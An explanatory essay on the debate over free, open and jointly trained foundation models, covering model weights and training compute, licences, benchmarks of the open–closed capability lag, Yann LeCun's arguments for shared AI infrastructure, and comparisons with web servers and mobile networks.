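# Free and open foundation models as shared global infrastructure: the case and the objections

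## What is an open foundation model?

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, on which people build many applications, such as chatbots, translation tools, coding assistants and systems that sort medical records. In everyday usage, it is "open" when its developer lets anyone download it. Such models are central to a dispute about who should own and control AI. Some researchers, most prominently the computer scientist Yann LeCun, want the main foundation models to be free, open and jointly trained by institutions around the world, as a shared resource comparable to the internet. Safety-focused critics answer that nobody can monitor or withdraw a powerful model once its developer has released it. Understanding the dispute requires knowing what a model consists of, what a release includes, and how good the open models are.

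### Weights and training

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. When someone enters text, the program uses the weights to calculate how likely each possible next word is. Whatever the model has learned about French grammar or organic chemistry is stored in the weights. Anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model, so Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) treats their availability as the key factor in whether a model is open.

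Developers set a model's weights by training it. In the first stage, pretraining, they run an enormous amount of general text through the model and adjust the weights a little at a time to improve its predictions. As a rule of thumb, pretraining a model with N weights on D tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, provided the model uses every weight for every token. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, lists 8.1 × 10²³ operations for Llama 2-70B, a model with 70 billion weights that Meta released in 2023, which implies about two trillion tokens. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model of January 2026, took seven times as many operations as Llama 2-70B. Its figure for OpenAI's closed GPT-5 is about eighty times that of Llama 2-70B, though Epoch labels this figure speculative.

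By the same arithmetic, adapting a model takes far less compute than pretraining one, which is why thousands of groups adapt models and very few pretrain them. Suppose a university wants Llama 2-70B to handle Swahili better and has 20 billion tokens of Swahili text. Training the model further on that text, which is called continued pretraining, takes about one percent of the compute used in the original run. Fine-tuning the model on 20 million tokens of sample questions and good answers takes about a hundred-thousandth.

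The training stages differ in effect as well as cost. Pretraining gives the model its general command of language and its factual knowledge. Continued pretraining adds knowledge, such as a language the original data hardly covered, but sometimes weakens older skills. Fine-tuning mostly changes how the model uses what it has already learned, including its tone, its format and which requests it refuses. Advocates of shared models hope it can also change the values its answers reflect. The boundaries between stages are loose, and the leading developers now spend heavily on later training too. A person who downloads the finished weights gets the results of every stage.

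### Degrees of openness

Anthropic's Claude is a closed model. Its weights stay on computers that Anthropic or a licensed host controls, and customers can only send it text and get text back. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is an open-weight model. Anyone can download the weights, but Moonshot does not release the data or the full training code. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle releases Olmo with its weights, training data and code, and a Swiss public consortium does the same with Apertus, which it trained on public supercomputers. Such models are open-source in the full sense, because outsiders can study how the developers made them and, with enough money, reproduce them. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a Harvard lecture by a researcher who helped build Olmo, places these cases along a spectrum. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall between Kimi and Olmo because Nvidia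 has published much of their data but not all of it.

The Open Source Initiative, which has maintained the definition of open-source software since 1998, now has a separate definition for AI. It is based on the four freedoms to use, study, modify and share a system, which the Initiative lists in *State of the Source at ATO 2025*. As a compromise, the definition requires enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It does not require the full dataset because, as Mozilla noted when it welcomed the definition, sharing whole datasets can be difficult in practice.

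Most developers don't meet even this softened requirement. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none came with the data recipe the definition asks for. (This requirement comes from the AI definition, although the ten criteria Mozilla prints beneath the result come from the 1998 software definition, which doesn't mention training data.) So "open-source AI" in a headline nearly always means open weights. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) argues that the difference matters because, without data or code, the original developer's decisions become the defaults for everyone who builds on the model. About 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for publishing open models, so a small number of developers set many of these defaults.

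Open models also differ in their licences. DeepSeek's models and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 use the MIT licence, which allows nearly any use. Kimi K3 has a custom licence. According to Lambert, it requires companies that sell access to the model to have a separate agreement with Moonshot above a $20 million threshold, and very large products to display the name "Kimi K3". Lambert doubts that such branding rules have ever had much effect. Google's terms for its early Gemma models reserved a right to restrict use remotely. Courts have not yet tested many of these licence terms.

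### What a release hands over

With downloaded weights, a hospital can run a model on its own machines with no internet connection, so patient records never leave the building. It can keep one version for years, whereas a hosted service might change or retire the model. It can also fine-tune the model on its own data without asking anyone, inspect its internal calculations, compress it to fit cheaper hardware, and, if the licence allows, publish the result. Customers of a closed model can do these things only if the developer allows it. Some services offer fine-tuning, but CSET observes that the developer mediates or oversees it.

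Developers lose the control that users gain. A company that runs a model as a service can log requests, filter answers, close an account, or repair a flaw for every customer overnight. It can do none of this with copies that other people hold, and it cannot know how many copies exist or recall them. Its remaining control is the licence, which restrains only people who fear a lawsuit.

Someone with the right to run a model may lack the hardware to do so. Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion weights, which at one byte each take up about 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than any single graphics processor holds. Mozilla found that the best model that fits on one server scores ten points below the top on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used composite of test scores, and the best that fits on one processor scores twenty-three points below. Use reflects these hardware limits. Models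 with under a billion weights make up 83% of all downloads to date among models of known size, and those with over 100 billion make up 1%, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese news account of Hugging Face's summer report.

A service also includes hosting, security certification, monitoring and support, which do not come with a download. In a 2026 developer survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, projects with open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than projects with closed ones. Developers most often named the cost of computing as an obstacle (27%), while only 17% said the models were not good enough.

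### From LLaMA to Kimi K3

Open language models existed before 2023. In 2022, Meta released OPT and a large volunteer collaboration trained BLOOM. The present wave began in February 2023 with Meta's LLaMA. Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied, and about a week later a copy was circulating online. In July Meta released Llama 2 openly, under a licence that allowed most commercial use. Mistral, a French start-up, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates also released open models that year, but Meta remained the leading developer of open models for some time, up to Llama 3.1 in July 2024, whose largest version had 405 billion weights.

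The lead in open models then moved to China. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, which works through problems in writing before it answers, in January 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 followed within months. OpenAI released two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025, but every 2026 entry in Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models, which runs to August 2026, is Chinese: GLM-5, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

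Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, all Chinese, are still the leading makers of open models. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO*, put the Chinese share of Hugging Face downloads at 41% in August, and developers have built more than 170,000 derivative models on Alibaba's Qwen alone. Mozilla found that eight of the ten models with the most traffic that month on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many competing models, had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. American companies also build on Chinese models. Most American open models with over 100 billion weights released between January and July 2026 were versions of Chinese ones, though that count includes models that were only compressed or converted to another format as well as those that were trained further. Western releases picked up again in the autumn, with models from Thinking Machines, Mistral, Meta,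 Nvidia and Reflection, and on December 1 Amazon's Ergo became the strongest American open-weight model.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between open and closed models is usually measured as the time since a closed model first reached the best open model's current score. Estimates for 2026 mostly fall between two and seven months, and much of the spread comes from differences in what they measure.

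Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, to measure how far open-weight models trail the leading models. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or 8 points on the index, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. This test is lenient because an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in just 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark data. When Epoch required the open model's own score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

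*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares plain scores on a different composite, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. On December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and the closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A closed model had first reached Kimi's score some 93 days earlier. This method is closer to Epoch's strict test but gives about half the lag, and because the indices and months differ, it is hard to tell how much of the difference is real progress. The lag also depends on the day of measurement. It was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until the next strong open release. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

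*State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026), the company's autumn report, relies on a third composite ranking, AI World. On that ranking, the lag behind closed models is two to five months, according to a Chinese news summary of the report, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026).

Mozilla found a gap of three points between open and closed models on the Artificial Analysis index in September. It also estimated the lag from the length of task a model can finish. The research group METR measures this as a "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Mozilla's fit to METR's data puts open models 4.4 months behind. On the same fit, closed models' horizons double every 5.5 months, so they are about 1.74 times as long as open models' (2^(4.4/5.5)). A closed-model horizon of twelve hours would correspond to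 an open-model horizon of about seven.

In Mozilla's fit, open models double their horizon every 3.9 months, and at the fitted rates they would catch up with closed models in about eleven months. Other measurements give little support for the idea that the gap is closing. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, slightly less than its figure for 2026. Raschka's lags at release go up and down: 71 days for Llama 3.1, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Open models seem to be keeping pace a few months behind, which is an achievement given how fast the frontier is moving.

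The gap between open and closed models also varies widely by kind of work, which an average doesn't show. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test that runs every model in the same agent program, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69% of tasks, compared with 70% for Claude Fable 5 and 74% for the top model. GLM-5.3 cost $3.99 a task and Fable 5 cost $13.41. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 13%, and most of the other open models under 10%. In professional knowledge work, Mozilla reports that Fable 5 leads Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points. By the standard Elo formula, graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time.

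The gap between open and closed models is relatively wide in cyber capability, the area that matters most to the critics. Barry ranked GLM-5.3 first among open models on Epoch's cyber index in October 2026, in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the earlier GLM-5.2 and found it four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months in its internal tests of earlier open models.

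All these figures may somewhat overstate how well open models compare with closed ones. Epoch cites evidence that open models do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public tests. Lambert, who supports open models, concedes in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open models with the same scores. The comparisons also exclude models that closed laboratories have built but not released.

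## Why do advocates want foundation models to be shared infrastructure?

Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, makes the best-known case for sharing foundation models. LeCun set up Meta's AI research laboratory in 2013, pressed the company to release its Llama models, and left at the end of 2025. He now chairs the start-up AMI Labs and is chief science adviser to the AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations that promotes open AI.

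LeCun's case for sharing foundation models is mainly political. He expects people to get nearly everything they read through AI assistants, and he thinks it dangerous for a handful of companies to own them. Gupta's *AI Platforms will Control What Everybody Sees* quotes a talk in which LeCun compared such assistants to the internet, as infrastructure that everybody shares.

### LeCun's argument

LeCun makes the argument in speeches and interviews, usually in a few minutes and in varying order. Set out in full, it runs roughly as follows:

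1. AI assistants will soon mediate most of what people read and learn.
2. Every assistant is biased, and no engineering can produce one that everybody accepts as neutral.
3. A free society needs sources of information with many different biases, which is why it needs a varied press. It will therefore need many different assistants.
4. Very few companies or countries can afford to pretrain a good base model.
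5. Many groups can afford to fine-tune one, and fine-tuning changes a model enough to produce a genuinely different assistant.
6. So there should be at least one good base model that anyone can download and fine-tune.

LeCun tends to say that AI assistants will mediate "all" of our information. This is a forecast, which he supports by observing that people already ask assistants questions instead of going to a library or a primary source, and by predicting that smart glasses will keep an assistant with them all day. His argument doesn't require "all", because it would matter a good deal who made the assistants even if they supplied only a third of what people learn about politics.

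Yann LeCun's claim about bias is partly conceptual. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* records a 2024 interview he gave while critics were mocking Google's Gemini for generating pictures of Black Nazi soldiers. LeCun argued that some facts are beyond dispute, but people disagree about what counts as bias in everything else, so a correction that satisfies one group offends another. A large company has customers in every group and can't risk offending many of them, so it makes its product cautious, and some customers still object.

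The argument that no assistant is neutral is persuasive for religion, morals and politics, but it matters less for someone who wants help with a spreadsheet. Even without a neutral assistant, some assistants may be less slanted than others, and a single assistant might still be able to describe several points of view fairly.

The need for variety is a value judgement, and the conclusion depends on it. A reader who doesn't care whether citizens hear competing views could accept every factual claim on the list and still see no reason for an open base model. The claims about cost are empirical, and the arithmetic of training supports them. LeCun mostly assumes that fine-tuning changes the views a model expresses as well as its style, which is also an empirical claim.

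### From American leadership to joint training

LeCun's concern about concentrated control has changed little since 2023, but he now proposes a broader remedy. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, LeCun (2023) told the US Senate's intelligence committee that sharing current AI tools would help American companies stay ahead of adversaries, so that foundation models would be developed in the United States and "share our values". He wanted one open model to serve as an industry standard, instead of dozens of companies each building their own. He also said not every model can or should be open.

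LeCun took a more internationalist view in an early reply to a campaigner for AI regulation, preserved in the forum thread *Regulate Us!*. He writes that AI platforms will hold all human knowledge and culture, so everyone should be able to contribute to them, much as people contribute to Wikipedia.

In the 2024 podcast interview, LeCun described a company such as Meta paying for the base model and releasing it, with others contributing by fine-tuning it. He mentioned a project, funded by a founder of the Indian company Infosys, to make Llama 2 work in all 22 of India's official languages, and a start-up that wanted to bring medical information to people in Senegal in their own languages. When Fridman asked how Meta could afford to give its models away, LeCun answered that the company already had a huge customer base to earn money from, and that releasing the base model didn't reduce those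 earnings. The shared base therefore depended on a company finding it convenient to give away.

In December 2024, at the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024), LeCun named two conditions for a world of numerous and diverse AI systems. Foundation models must be free and open-source, and institutions must train them collaboratively in data centres around the world. He asked governments to collect cultural material, provide supercomputers in several regions, agree on a procedure for distributed training, and keep regulation from hindering open models. He still worked at Meta, and he cited its Llama models, with 650 million downloads and 85,000 published derivatives, as evidence for the value of openness.

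Current AI (2025), a partnership launched at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, announced $400 million in funding from the French government, other governments, foundations, and companies including Google and Salesforce. It planned to widen access to datasets and invest in open-source tools, with linguistic diversity as one of its focus areas. These aims are related to, but broader than, a single shared model.

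LeCun explained his reason for joint training most clearly in a conversation in Geneva that July, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025). He argued that a model meant to contain all human knowledge has to learn from material held in particular countries, some of it not yet digitised. Those countries won't hand it over unless they get something in return, and they want control of their own AI. He therefore proposed that each region train on its own data, on its own computers, and share only the resulting weights. The moderator, Nicholas Thompson, told him that the audience had hooted with approval at the words "data sovereignty".

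LeCun also tried to interest Meta's leadership in a large role in joint training, but the idea "didn't quite fly", as he said in his June 2026 keynote for the AI day at UN Open Source Week. After leaving Meta, he helped start Project Tapestry, the AI Alliance's attempt to build a jointly trained model. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) gives a transcript of the keynote, in which LeCun repeated his Security Council message. He added that open models were the only route to sovereignty for most countries, and predicted that a worldwide collaboration could outperform the proprietary systems.

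These later speeches pair "sovereignty" with "diversity", but a country can have the first without the second. A government that fine-tunes a model and installs it in every school and ministry has gained sovereignty, while its citizens still have one assistant with one slant. The comparison with the press supports giving each reader a choice, whereas sovereignty gives the choice to each state, and some states would deny it to their citizens.

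### Free, open, jointly trained and adaptable

LeCun told the Security Council that foundation models should be free of charge, open, jointly trained, and adaptable to each culture. A model could have any one of these properties without the other three.

- **Free only.** A company offers a chatbot at no charge, keeps the weights, and gives users no way to retrain it.
- **Open only.** A company publishes its weights under a licence that charges businesses and forbids altered versions.
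- **Jointly trained only.** Ten governments train a model together, keep the weights secret, and sell a standard service to everyone else.
- **Adaptable only.** A company keeps its weights but lets paying customers fine-tune the model through its service.

Supporters sometimes use evidence for one of these claims as if it supported them all. Llama's downloads show that many people want open weights, but they aren't evidence for joint training, since Meta trained Llama alone. The Indian language project is evidence of demand for adaptation, which a sufficiently flexible closed service might have met.

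The AI Alliance argues separately for joint training. In its launch announcement for Tapestry, it points out that the institution that makes an open-weight model usually still makes the main decisions about its training data, objectives, design and evaluation. A ministry that fine-tunes Alibaba's Qwen starts from Alibaba's choice of training data and languages. This is a good reason to want a say in pretraining, but each participant may not get much of one, because a hundred institutions training one model still have to agree on one mixture of data and one design.

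### Are many assistants like a varied press?

LeCun's comparison of AI assistants to the press is strongest as an argument against monopoly. Liberal democracies don't rely on a single newspaper, however well-meaning its owner, and he sees no reason they should rely on a single AI assistant. He adds that science also advances when people disagree and argue until they reach a consensus.

However, newspapers differ because they have different owners and reporters. Assistants fine-tuned from one base model have more in common, like local papers that write their own editorials but fill their news pages with copy from the same agency. The papers' opinions vary, but the agency chooses which events they cover. If a base model was trained on almost no text about Senegalese land law, every assistant built on it starts with the same gap.

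LeCun's forecast makes this a serious problem. He told Thompson that he expected the market to settle, as the operating system market did, on one or two dominant open platforms, with two or three proprietary ones serving niches. Nearly all the variety would then have to come from fine-tuning. He could fairly reply that a jointly trained base would have fewer gaps because it would be trained on everyone's material. But the press comparison would then depend on joint training, although it did not in 2024.

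*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) gave a range of language models 100 open-ended requests and measured how similar their answers were in meaning. The average similarity between two models' answers was generally 71% to 82%, and higher for some pairs. When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, the answers fell into two main clusters. If separately trained models are this alike, more assistants may add little variety.

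The size of the effect is in dispute. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the original study compared answers to the same request with answers to different requests. Two poems about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe, even if the poets have nothing else in common. A better baseline would be answers to the same request that express truly different ideas. The paper also gives five lines of evidence against the finding about time metaphors.

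*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares models with people answering the same prompts. Across 23 models and 13 languages, the models' answers, whether from one model or several, were more alike than the people's. Similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model and 0.750 between answers from different models, so switching models gives more variety than asking one model again. This only partly supports LeCun's case, because the variety was between models built by different companies, and assistants fine-tuned from one base could well be more alike. Open-ended writing is also an indirect guide to political slant, since two assistants might choose the same metaphor for time and disagree about immigration.

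Fridman raised the opposite worry, that the technology could divide voters further if the left and right each have their own model. LeCun answered that there must be limits, as there are to free speech, and that every system could have a minimum set of guardrails to which communities add their own. This addresses dangerous content more than division. Democracies tolerate a partisan press, which also divides people, but a slanted assistant is harder to catch because it talks to each user in private. A newspaper prints the same edition for everyone, so its opponents can read and answer it.

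### Other reasons for openness

Supporters of open models also argue that they promote competition. LeCun told the Senate that open models let businesses build products on technology they could not have made themselves. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, made a similar case to the House Science Committee in 2023. According to VentureBeat, he said that open science and open-source software had powered AI's progress and served American interests.

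Researchers want access to models for their own work. In Geneva, Thompson asked whether there was any evidence yet that openness makes AI safer. LeCun cited the record of open-source software and the many academic safety studies that were possible only because researchers could run and modify a model themselves. Those studies are evidence that openness helps people study safety, but LeCun offered little beyond the software analogy to show that it makes models safer.

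Open models can improve privacy because data can stay on the user's own machines. LeCun mentioned this benefit and lower cost at the UN in 2026.

For governments, the strongest reason is independence from foreign suppliers. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward*, reports that delegates from Morocco, Sierra Leone and Jamaica agreed with LeCun at the UN meeting that countries in the Global South need open-source AI to be more than consumers. Alberto Gago, head of Spain's AI supervisory agency, told the same meeting that digital sovereignty means letting societies, not "a few techno bros", decide their technological future.

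Advocates had a recent example of a government cutting off access to models. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country and including its own employees, from using its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could comply only by switching both models off for every customer. The company believed the government was concerned about a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, and it considered the response disproportionate. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that by several accounts this was the first export control on particular AI models rather than chips.

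The government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic announced the return of Fable worldwide on June 30. A hospital in Lyon that had built a service on Fable 5 would have lost it overnight, for over two weeks, because of a dispute that involved neither the hospital nor France. No government could have switched off a downloaded model in this way, which is also why critics worry about such models. Kitson (2026), in *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*, reports that LeCun, speaking at a Paris trade fair while the order was still in force, compared it to a ban on the printing press.

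Many of these advocates would also gain from what they recommend. Meta expected to profit from a large community building on Llama, and Hugging Face's business is hosting open models. LeCun lists Nvidia, AMD and Intel among the groups interested in Tapestry, and chipmakers would sell more if every country trained and ran its own AI. These interests don't make the advocates' arguments wrong, but they help explain why so many companies like the idea.

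Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, supports openness but thinks it is not enough. He also wants investment, training, and a global fund for countries that need help, according to *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1* (Richardson, 2026).

### Could there be many assistants without an open base?

LeCun says open platforms are the only way to get a wide variety of assistants, but there are at least three other ways to try.

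The most obvious alternative is **competition among closed models**. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already compete, and a customer who dislikes one can switch to another. During the June order, Anthropic's older models and its rivals' products stayed available, so a user with accounts at two companies could have kept working. LeCun objects that the competitors are few, come from two countries, and all want to avoid offending a mass market, which pushes them towards the same cautious middle. His point about geography is hard to answer, because three American suppliers offer little protection against a decision by the American government. His point about caution is less certain, because a smaller company can win customers by being different, as partisan newspapers do.

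A second possibility is **closed models that customers can adapt**. A developer could let a school system, a church or a political party fine-tune its model or give it standing instructions about outlook and tone. This would meet much of the demand for variety and spare customers the cost of running a large model. It would also weaken LeCun's point about mass-market caution, since the developer would no longer need one set of answers to please everybody. But the developer would still set the limits on what customers could change, and could revise those limits later. That would not reassure a government that fears being cut off, though it may be tolerable for a publisher that wants a chatbot to answer questions about its books.

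Countries could also build **separate national models**, which would differ from one another more deeply than fine-tuned copies because each country would choose its own pretraining data. LeCun accepts that a number of countries can do this. The results, he told the UN, are good but not great, and people will just use the best system around. (Richardson's summary applies "good but not great" to the proprietary models, but in Belshaw's transcript he is plainly talking about the national ones.)

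Rough arithmetic supports his argument about cost. Suppose ten countries can each afford 10²⁴ operations of training. Working separately, each could train a model with about as much compute as Llama 2-70B, which dates from 2023. If they pooled their budgets and wasted nothing in doing so, they could train one model with 10²⁵ operations. That is nearly twice Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5, but only about 15% of its speculative figure for GPT-5.

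Public money could change these calculations. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who spoke right after LeCun at the Security Council, asked governments to invest heavily in AI and to create a multilateral research institute that would pool resources across nations. She shares his aim of spreading the benefits of AI, but she didn't propose requiring the institute to release the weights of its models.

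Variety does not strictly require an open base model. Competition and customisation could supply a fair amount of it, and national models might supply a deeper kind. The case for openness is stronger when the aim is independence, because a closed supplier can always withdraw its service. It is stronger still for countries too poor to pretrain their own models.

Those countries can, however, download Qwen or Kimi today and fine-tune it instead of waiting for a joint project. But they can't make Alibaba or Moonshot release the next version, or influence what goes into it. Models are improving so quickly that a country relying on these releases could have an outdated model within a year of the last one. A jointly trained model would guard against that, provided its partners could build it and keep paying for its successors.

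## Does the comparison with the internet and mobile networks hold?

LeCun supports his case for shared models by arguing that AI is becoming infrastructure and that infrastructure tends to become open over time. He made this argument to the Project Tapestry partners at their first meeting, in Paris in May 2026, according to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026). At the UN a month later, he said that open systems had displaced proprietary ones in internet servers and mobile network software, and that AI would go the same way. He called this outcome inevitable, which would make restrictions on open models futile as well as harmful.

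### What counts as infrastructure

*An Economic Theory of Infrastructure and Commons Management*, by the legal scholar Brett Frischmann (2005), proposes a definition of infrastructure broad enough to cover roads, telephone networks, lakes and the internet. A resource is infrastructure if many people can use it at once without using it up, if they want it mainly as an input to other things they produce, and if those things vary widely and include benefits to the public as well as goods for sale. A road system, for example, is valuable mostly because of the trade, work and visits it makes possible.

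Foundation models easily meet the conditions about use. People value them mainly for the many applications that developers build on them, and some of the results, such as published research, benefit people who never use a model.

The condition about sharing is harder to meet. Weights meet it completely, since one more download leaves no less for anyone else, but running a model takes processors, memory and electricity that other people then can't use. By the usual rule of thumb, generating one token takes about two arithmetic operations per weight, so a 500-token answer from Llama 2-70B takes about 7 × 10¹³ operations. About 12 billion such answers take as much computing as the model's pretraining did. If a billion people each asked ten questions a day, they would reach 12 billion answers in just over a day.

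Frischmann allows for resources with limited capacity, which he calls "partially (non)rival". Yochai Benkler, another legal scholar, thinks the term may confuse people, because such resources can run short, though they are plentiful over much of their use. A motorway at night can take another car at almost no cost, but every answer from a model costs something to produce, so a model in use is more like an electricity supply. Electricity grids are infrastructure too, but a country that downloads free weights has something like the design of a power station, and must still pay to build and fuel it.

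Frischmann also has an economic argument for openness. Customers pay for infrastructure according to what they gain from it. A rural clinic that uses a model to advise new mothers can't charge the whole district for having healthier children, so it may be unable to afford the model even if the benefit to society would far exceed the price. Markets will therefore undersupply such users. This is a good reason to make AI cheap for them, but Frischmann calls a resource "open" if everyone in a community can use it, whoever they are and whatever they intend to do. Motorists have open access to a motorway without receiving a copy of it. A closed model could come close to this standard if its owner served all customers on equal terms, or if a government subsidised their access.

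Frischmann also doesn't think that owners should open all infrastructure to every use. He imagines a rule that keeps big trucks off a highway at rush hour so that everyone else can drive freely. The AI equivalent might be a service that anyone can use, but not for help designing pathogens. An operator can enforce such a rule on its own service, but nobody can reliably enforce it on downloaded weights.

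### Web servers around 2000

LeCun's first example in Belshaw's transcript is the hardware and software used to run websites. He says that in the late 1990s, anyone starting a website had to buy proprietary hardware from companies such as Sun Microsystems, Dell and Hewlett-Packard, and run their proprietary operating systems on it. In the early 2000s, commodity hardware and open-source software "completely wiped out" these systems.

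Part of the change came earlier. *Apache Server Still the King* (Lewell, 1998) reported that Apache, an open-source program that sends web pages to people's browsers, already served 50.34% of 1.8 million surveyed sites in January 1998. By October 2000 it had about 60% to Microsoft's 20%, according to *The October Netcraft Web Server Survey is Out* (Reichard, 2000). But for years Apache often ran on proprietary operating systems. *Apache Usage in the Most Popular Web Sites* (Reichard, 2000) found that CNET's main site and one of ZDNet's ran Apache on Solaris, Sun's proprietary operating system.

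Sun's business then collapsed, much as LeCun describes. Standard Intel chips caught up with its specialised ones, and Linux offered a free alternative to Solaris. Microsoft's relatively cheap proprietary software also took customers from Sun. Dell, which LeCun lists among the old guard, benefited because it sold inexpensive machines with those Intel chips. Computerworld's *Where did Sun go wrong?* recounts that Hewlett-Packard and IBM also adapted, by embracing the new technologies and building up their service businesses. By the time it was published, Sun had lost $1.9 billion in two quarters and had been negotiating a sale to IBM.

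LeCun's main point still holds after these corrections. Free software and cheap hardware replaced expensive proprietary systems in the internet's infrastructure within about a decade, and companies as large as IBM and Oracle backed the change because it served their interests.

The services built on that base are less encouraging for LeCun's political argument. Google and Facebook run their services on Linux, yet they keep the code that ranks search results and posts to themselves. Open server software made it much cheaper to publish a website, but it didn't stop a few companies from gaining great influence over which websites people saw. Two or three assistants could likewise become dominant while running on an open base model. LeCun could answer that a base model is much closer to a finished assistant than Linux is to Google Search, so a newcomer who starts from one has less left to build.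 That is true of the software, but a newcomer would still have to win users from companies that already have a billion.

### What runs on a phone mast

In his second example, LeCun told the UN that most phones other than iPhones run an open-source operating system, and that they connect to a tower running "an open source software stack based on Linux". The claim about phones is roughly right. Android's core is open source, although the Google apps and services on most Android phones are not.

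The claim about towers is only partly true. A mast needs radios, computers, an operating system, and software that turns radio signals into calls and data. *Running Cellular Network Infrastructure on Linux* notes that suppliers traditionally kept all of this proprietary. Some operators have since moved the software onto ordinary servers. At Verizon's first Ericsson site of this type, Intel supplied the processors and Red Hat supplied an open-source, Linux-based platform, but the software that handles the radio traffic was Ericsson's commercial product. Red Hat has a similar arrangement with another supplier, Mavenir, which also owns its radio software.

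Open-source radio software does exist, and *Benchmarking Open-Source O-RAN and 5G NTN Stacks on Embedded ARM Platforms* (2026) traces nearly all of it to two families, one from the Irish company Software Radio Systems and one from the French research institute EURECOM. Researchers use both heavily, but commercial operators mostly don't yet. One aim of *An intensive vRAN deployment with OpenAirInterface* (2026) is to move towards using such software in commercial products.

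In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) set up a body to develop the first family, called OCUDU, which began with money from the Pentagon's FutureG office and an industry consortium. The chief executive of Software Radio Systems said that OCUDU "moves the industry closer to the 'Linux of RAN'", which implies that the industry isn't there yet. RAN is the radio access network, the part of a mobile network that connects phones to everything else. When Intel joined later in the year, the Linux Foundation's *OCUDU Ecosystem Foundation Welcomes Intel as a Premier Member* still referred to a "transition from innovation to production". LeCun may eventually be right about towers, since Ericsson and Nokia are both founding members.

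Meanwhile the market for radio access networks has become more concentrated. Huawei, Ericsson, Nokia, ZTE and Samsung took 96% of worldwide revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Fierce Network's *RAN market growth continues in 2Q 2026, says Dell’Oro Group* (2026). TelecomLead's *Global RAN Market Stabilizes in 2025* reports that a standard measure of concentration reached a ten-year high in 2025.

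### Open standards and open code

A Samsung phone works with an Ericsson mast because both companies follow the same published standards, whether or not either publishes its code. PolicyTracker's *An overview of the key engineering, legal and policy issues* explains that a partnership called 3GPP develops these standards, which also specify the radio bands that equipment can use. Open-source programs can still fail to work together if they follow different standards.

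Anyone can read the standards, but that doesn't make them free to use. A single standard may involve hundreds or even thousands of patents belonging to many companies (Jókúti, 2024, *A FRAND in need*). Most standards bodies ask the owners to promise licences on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms, and companies often go to court over what those words mean. ETSI's *Intellectual Property Rights (IPRs)* warns that permission to copy text from a standard never includes a licence for the patents. An operator also needs the right to broadcast on particular frequencies, and governments usually sell or grant that right. Anyone with the money and the licences can build a compatible network, but hardly anyone can build one for free.

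Even when a standard is published, companies can disagree about whether it is open in practice. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Cellular Industry’s Clash Over the Movement to Remake Networks*, an Ericsson researcher accepts that suppliers add proprietary techniques to standard interfaces but denies that this stops their equipment from working together. An executive at Parallel Wireless, a smaller rival, says that each supplier has created its own "flavor" and that the interfaces are not really open.

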